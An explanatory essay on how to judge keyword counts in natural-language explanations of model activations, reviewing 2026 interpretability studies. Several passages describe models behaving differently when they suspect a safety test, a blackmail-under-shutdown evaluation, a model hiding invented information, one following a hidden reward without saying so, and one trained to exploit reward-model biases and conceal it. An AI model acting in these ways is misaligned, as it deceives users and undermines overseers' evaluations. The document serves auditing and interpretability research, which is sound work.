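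Lek and colleagues measured the share of claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support, which was between 76 and 93% for the four openly released NLAs. This overstates how many claims are false, because a correct claim about what the model plans to write could count as unsupported. In the couplet, for example, the text up to the line break didn't mention a rabbit. The same explanations were still very informative, since another language model that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97 to 99% of the time.

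Lek and colleagues attribute some of the problem to the reward. The usual reconstructor makes a single guess at the activation, so correct information can go unrewarded. For example, if activations point left, right, up or down with equal probability, an explanation might correctly rule out up and down. Left and right still average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than before.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the explanation settles the question and earns a reward. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and reduced the share of unsupported claims:

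| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims were still unsupported, so a better reward doesn't remove the need to check keywords against the text.

### Changing the model or its input

A researcher can't tell from the text whether a model suspects a test or intends to deceive someone. To test such a claim, the researcher can change something that should make it more or less true and see whether the explanations change too.

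Researchers can test explanations by manipulating a model's activations in ways that make the correct answer known. Bazzani and Mossing took vectors for 58 concepts, added them to Qwen3-8B's activations one at a time, and checked whether the explanations mentioned the concept. They left out xylophones because that vector didn't make the model talk about xylophones. Without checking a vector's effect on the model's output, a researcher might blame the explainer for missing a concept that was never there.

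Bazzani and Mossing also gave the model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. A judge then checked explanations from the invented passage for signs that the model was making something up, such as a reference to "mock license records". The judge found such signs in only about 1% of transcripts without an invention, so a positive result is meaningful. However, scores varied so much between training runs that they did not use the test to compare NLAs.

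Explanations about suspicion of a test are harder to check, because no one can be certain of making a model suspect one. Such suspicion matters because a model that recognizes a safety test may behave better there than in real use. In one test, Anthropic examines whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an explanation contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

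To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the grader that agreed with hand labels on 97% of 186 explanations. It checked explanations at 50 random response tokens per transcript, excluding tool calls, and flagged the transcript if at least one was positive. A separate grader checked whether the model had voiced a suspicion in its response.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and they took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten no suspicion appeared in the model's output. Rates just above 5% are weak evidence, because with two hits in 50 the true floor could be as high as 13%.

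This comparison also has a more basic weakness, which is that tests differ from ordinary conversations in topic and format, and many benchmarks are easy to recognize. An explainer could infer "SWE-bench" from the format of a task even if the model under study had not identified the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer might infer more than the activation contains.

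They therefore also changed the model's internal state directly. They created a steering vector for test awareness by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding the vector at every layer raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The six included MMLU and GPQA, two question-answering benchmarks on which the model voiced no suspicion. Of nine separate alignment evaluations, six had rates near zero before steering, and the rate on the other three fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more of the vector.

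Steering, by contrast, isolates one property, but it also changes the activations given to the explainer, so the explanations may describe the added vector rather than a suspicion the model would form on its own.

Editing the input avoids this. For eleven evaluations, Claude rewrote the user's prompt to sound more realistic and left the system prompt alone. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measured rate was lower or unchanged on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise and some rates were already too low to fall much.

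None of the three manipulations would be convincing alone, but they have different weaknesses, and the rate moved in the predicted direction each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the rate tracks the model's suspicion. They warn that it is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Checking a different number of tokens would also give a different rate. They recommend using the rate only to compare evaluations or conditions.

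Researchers can test a single word in the same way, by editing it in the explanation and observing the model's behaviour. In the rabbit couplet, the edited explanation contained "mouse", so the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did.

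The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of one token in the system prompt. They converted the edits into an average change in activation and applied it at that token. This made odd answers more common, and it worked better than a random vector. Since the edits didn't name any number to write, this is good evidence that "reward" described something the model was using. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the result did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

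The random vector is a minimum control for testing a word on a keyword list. A stricter control would edit an equally common scaffold word in the same explanations. If changing "structured" altered the model's answers as much as changing "reward", the effect would have little to do with rewards.

### When a word is missing

If "deception" never appears in the explanations, the model may not represent deception, or the explainer may be unable to report it. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a positive control, a case where the concept is certainly present.

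*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) shows how much an activation oracle's answers can depend on the question it is asked. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, although the car has to be at the car wash. For the positive control, Jo took 16 responses that recommended walking, gave the oracle the activations from the recommendation, and changed only the question put to the oracle.

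| Question to the oracle | Answers recovered |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

With only the top question, a researcher could have concluded that the activations don't encode the answer. The value of a missing answer depends on two rates. Let d be the probability that the oracle gives an answer when the activation encodes it, and b the probability that it gives the same answer when the activation doesn't. If the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, then after the answer fails to appear

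probability that the activation encodes it = (1 − d) / [ (1 − d) + (1 − b) ]

For the top question, d is about 12.5%. Even if b were zero, a missing answer would lower the probability only from 50% to 47%. For the question that names both options, d is about 69%. Jo estimated b by asking the same question about unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic. The oracle answered "walk" in 4 of 23 cases, or 17%. With these values, a missing "walk" lowers the probability from 50% to 27%.

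On the unrelated prompts, the oracle answered "drive" 19 of 23 times. Since "drive" is its default answer, only "walk" is informative in this setup. Jo then asked about activations from just before the recommendation, and the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving. Jo calls these results preliminary because they come from one model, one layer and one question about a car wash.

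Bauer and colleagues observed a similar default in yes-or-no questions, where oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" regardless of the question. On a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, one oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated cases where the model was doing this from cases where it wasn't, with an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the word "yes" would have missed this signal.

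The layer and token position also matter. In the study of oracle confidence, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle found 41% of secret words from activations three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% from the middle. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations named the secret word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two NLAs on different layers of the model that exploits reward models. Only explanations from the earlier layer mentioned reward models, but those from the later layer often mentioned the model's individual biases.

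A positive control should use the same explainer, layer, kind of token and matching rule as the main count, and the same question if there is one. It should use the same concept where possible. Bersia and Gaintseva's "leaf" oracle would do much better on a control with "moon", which would hide its difficulty with "leaf". For an NLA, the researcher can write the concept into the text or add a steering vector for it.

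Sometimes the data already contain a positive control, such as transcripts in which the model says it suspects a test. On the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 voiced this suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains some of the misses, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even explanations of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it. In that evaluation, the absence of the word "test" from a transcript's explanations is therefore poor evidence that the model did not suspect one.

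## Judging published keyword counts

Five results from 2026 show what readers can and can't conclude when they apply these checks to other people's work. Four are word counts, and the fifth comes from condensing explanations into short labels.

### "Substring" and "phrase" in feature explanations

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start, and looked for each feature of one autoencoder in the other 95. It called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. Qwen3-32B wrote short explanations of the features from texts that activate them, and the researchers counted six words in these explanations. The ± values are 95% intervals.

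| Word | 1,020 unstable features | 6,547 stable features | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% ± 3.0 | 11.3% ± 0.8 | 3.4 |
| "starting" | 27.6% ± 2.7 | 5.2% ± 0.5 | 5.3 |
| "letter" | 10.8% ± 1.9 | 3.7% ± 0.5 | 2.9 |
| "phrase" | 4.1% ± 1.2 | 32.0% ± 1.1 | 0.13 |
| "expression" | 1.0% ± 0.6 | 5.8% ± 0.6 | 0.17 |
| "construction" | 0.8% ± 0.5 | 6.0% ± 0.6 | 0.13 |

The stable features are a good reference because the same explainer described both groups with the same prompt, so words it tends to use for any feature largely cancel out in the comparison. But the unstable features are also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The explainer might describe any rare feature in terms of substrings, and ruling this out would require comparing stable and unstable features that are equally rare. The researchers allowed for this difference in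 another experiment by switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but they did not account for it in the word counts.

The intervals treat explanations as independent, although features active on the same texts may get similar explanations. This hardly matters here because the gap for "substring" is 17.5 standard errors, so this similarity would have to inflate the variance about 80-fold before chance could plausibly account for the gap. However, all the features come from one autoencoder and one layer of GPT-2, so the intervals don't cover differences between models.

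The researchers don't say how they chose the six words. They describe a pattern they noticed while reading the explanations, so they probably counted the words in the same texts that suggested them. Even so, the weakest of the six gaps, for "letter", is 7.1 standard errors, and a Bonferroni correction for 5,000 words would require only 4.4. The six counts overlap, though, so they aren't separate findings. For example, one explanation of a stable feature mentions the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions, so it counts as a hit for two of the words.

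A bigger concern is that the count includes only explanations with a detection score above 0.7. To compute this score, the language model read an explanation and judged whether the feature was active in each of 14 new texts. The researchers had selected 12 of the 14 by how strongly the feature was active in them, so a model that always answered "yes" would score at least 12/14, or about 0.86, and pass. The filter may also affect the two groups differently, because unstable features had lower scores. If a third of the unstable features failed the filter and none of the failed explanations contained "substring", the unfiltered rate would be 26% instead of 38.9%. Publishing the unfiltered counts would show how much the filter changed the rates.

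The researchers also used the activations, rather than the explanations, to measure how many different tokens each feature responds to. Unstable features tend to respond to fewer, which fits the idea that they react to the spelling of particular words.

GPT-5 also learned to tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone and classified 88 of 100 new ones correctly. On the same kind of balanced test, calling a feature unstable whenever its explanation contains "substring" would be right only 64% of the time. The gap shows how little of the difference between the groups individual keywords capture, though GPT-5's accuracy isn't independent evidence about the features.

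The word is an even poorer guide in the full set, where it appears in about 397 explanations of unstable features and 740 of stable ones. The count therefore supports a claim about the two groups in this autoencoder, but an explanation containing the word can't be used to identify a feature as unstable. The pattern also seems limited to features that almost never recur. Among the 220 features with a match in 5 to 10% of the other autoencoders, "substring" and "phrase" were about equally common, at 21% each.

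### "XML tags" and dominant features

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also counted words in feature explanations. They ranked features by dominance (a feature's average share of the total activation) and divided them into quartiles. Mistral-7B explained each sampled feature, then used the explanation to rank three new texts by how strongly the feature was active. A feature's score is the share of rankings in exactly the right order, which would be one in six by guessing.

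For the word count, Zhang and Wang split the most and least dominant quartiles into high-scoring and low-scoring features and compared each of these four groups with the two middle quartiles. They report "XML tags" at +34.2% and "attributes" at +24.2% in explanations of low-scoring dominant features, and "conjunctions" at +16.6% and "text" at +13.4% in explanations of high-scoring dominant features.

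These percentages are ambiguous. If "+34.2%" means percentage points, a term could have risen from 1% of explanations to 35.2%, a lift of 35. If it means a relative increase, the same term would have risen from 1% to 1.34%. The text gives no group sizes or intervals for the words, or a cut-off between high and low scores.

Comparing against the middle quartiles removes the explainer's standard phrases, such as "This feature detects patterns". But dominant features with low scores are both more dominant than features in those quartiles and lower scoring on average (0.425 compared with 0.682). Comparing them with high-scoring dominant features would isolate the effect of score, and comparing them with low-scoring features from the least dominant quartile would isolate the effect of dominance.

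The most worrying sign is how specific some of the words are. "Datatype" and "minOccurs" also stood out for dominant features with low scores, and both are typical of files that define an XML format. A few such files may explain the whole result. In the typical setup, the example texts for one autoencoder came from 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens. A single XML file of 1,600 tokens would fill 100 of these sequences, and a feature had to be active in only 80 to qualify for the study. The same file could also count many times, because the study includes at least 126 autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. If they all processed the same text, many may have learned much the same XML feature.

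Zhang and Wang checked their main finding, that dominant features get lower scores, with a second explainer and judge. On six autoencoders, the average gap was between 3 and 19 percentage points for every combination of Mistral-7B and GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer and judge. The check compared only scores, but it also produced new explanations of the same features, and it would be easy to count "XML" in those. So far, the word count supports only a hypothesis that some dominant features respond to markup and are hard for Mistral-7B to explain. The markup itself is probably real, since the explanations quote actual tags.

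### Language names before a switch of language

The count of language names is much smaller but is better supported by outside evidence. It covers the five transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in another language, a different one each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared this count with mentions of other foreign languages, which stayed near zero.

This reference rules out an explainer that mentions foreign languages at random, but not one that habitually mentions Russian. The other transcripts can rule that out, just as secret-word models can serve as references for each other. The researchers published smoothed curves without intervals, but a simple permutation test is possible. Five languages can be assigned to five transcripts in 120 ways. If the real assignment fits the counts better than any other, as the curves suggest, the p-value is 1/120, or 0.8%.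 If the Russian transcript suggested the pattern, only the other four can test it. They allow 24 assignments, so the p-value can't be lower than 4.2%.

All five transcripts contain a switch, so the count can't show how often the model takes a user for a Russian speaker and still answers in English. For that, the researchers would need explanations of similar transcripts without a switch.

In the Russian transcript, the user's mention of vodka does not fully account for the results. The explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

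The early references led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is the most convincing outside check in these five cases, because the faulty data exist regardless of the explainer's output. The discovery supports a cause for the switching more directly than it supports any single explanation, and retraining the model without the faulty examples would test that cause. For these five conversations, the count is good evidence that the model represented the language long before using it.

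### Reward-model terms during NLA training

The second count by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracks reward-model terms in explanations of a Claude Haiku 3.5 version with a planted secret. This version was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, then trained to exploit 47 of them and hide this. The researchers used nine prompts, some general and some designed to trigger a bias, and took the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Mentions of the terms generally increased over NLA training, and some explanations named the Oxford study even when the prompt was general.

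The keyword counts were compared only with those from the same explainer at earlier stages, which leaves open where the words come from. The texts used for NLA training didn't mention the Oxford study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under study, which had been trained on text about it. The verbalizer could therefore write about reward models from what it learned in that training, whatever the activation contains. Explainers trained on biographies of invented people made this kind of mistake. A good control would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 given the same nine prompts. If the terms were just as common in those explanations, they would come from the verbalizer.

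Two findings suggest that the verbalizer's memory doesn't fully explain the terms. An NLA for a later layer, which presumably started from the same weights, didn't produce them. Earlier research with a different method also often found features about reward models at the marker where the researchers took the activations. Whether the terms come from memory or from the activations may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, since the verbalizer's memory comes from the same training. It does matter for any claim about what the model represents while it answers.

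The unexplained spike halfway through training has at least three possible causes: luck in sampling the explanations, false matches in the string search, or a temporary change in the explainer. Every stage used the same nine prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. Luck alone could produce the spike if each prompt had few explanations. With one explanation per prompt and a constant match rate of 50%, the highest of twenty stages would usually have seven or eight matches out of nine. Sampling again from the explainer from that stage would show whether luck was responsible, and reading the matches would reveal false ones.

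The researchers also gave the NLA to AI agents and asked them to find out why the model behaved as it did. Some succeeded without access to the model's training data. Typically, the agent got the model to show a bias, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. This shows that the terms are useful in an audit, but it doesn't show whether they come from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory. The count itself is evidence that this explainer, at this layer, became more likely to mention the planted secret during training.

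### Labels for forty features

An informal experiment with Gemma 3 27B used a language model to summarize NLA explanations instead of counting words in them. The experimenter picked 40 random features of a sparse autoencoder and took the five texts in which each feature was most active. An NLA explained the activation at the token where the feature peaked in each text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed the five explanations into one label. For comparison, Claude also wrote labels from the texts themselves, which is the usual method, and with a variant of the new method.

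Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each label and judged which of 20 snippets would activate the feature. All three kinds of label scored close to chance. In another test, which measured the numerical similarity between labels and snippets, about 40% of the labels of each kind were more similar to snippets that didn't activate the feature than to ones that did. The Wilson interval for 16 out of 40 is 26 to 55%, which includes the 50% expected from unrelated labels.

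The three methods may be equally good or equally bad, but the experiment can't show which, because it includes nothing known to work. A feature with an obvious meaning and a handwritten label would serve as a positive control. If that label also scored near chance, the problem would be in the test.

The choice of test texts probably contributed to the low scores. The labels were based on each feature's five strongest examples, while the test snippets that activated the feature came from the sixth to the fifteenth strongest. No short label could cover all of one feature's examples, because the top three were about selling things on the website Redbubble, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

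Many of the labels based on NLA explanations described unfinished syntax, such as phrases that require completion, and would fit almost any feature. The experimenter had cut off each text at the most active token, and NLA explanations usually end by describing the last token and what should come next. Asking a language model for a summary doesn't remove these scaffold words, because the model is given only one feature's explanations and can't compare them with those of other features. Including explanations of other features and asking for the difference would provide a reference. Exchanging labels between features would then test whether each label fits its own feature better than it fits the others.

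This experiment therefore supports only a narrow conclusion, that labels based on a feature's strongest examples did not predict its weaker ones.

### What to report

Based on what these five cases include and leave out, a report of a keyword count should state:

- for each word, how many explanations contain it and how many there are in each group, since a percentage increase alone is ambiguous
- how many different activations, transcripts, features and models the explanations come from, and which of these the error estimate treats as independent
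- the exact search terms and matching rule, with a few random hits from each group in context
- how the researchers chose the words, and whether they counted them in new explanations
- any filter, with the counts before and after it
- the reference corpus, and how it differs from the target apart from the property of interest
- the explainer, its prompt and sampling settings, and the model it started from
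- the result of at least one check outside the explanations, and of a positive control if the claim is that something is absent
- any result the researchers can't explain, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the spike
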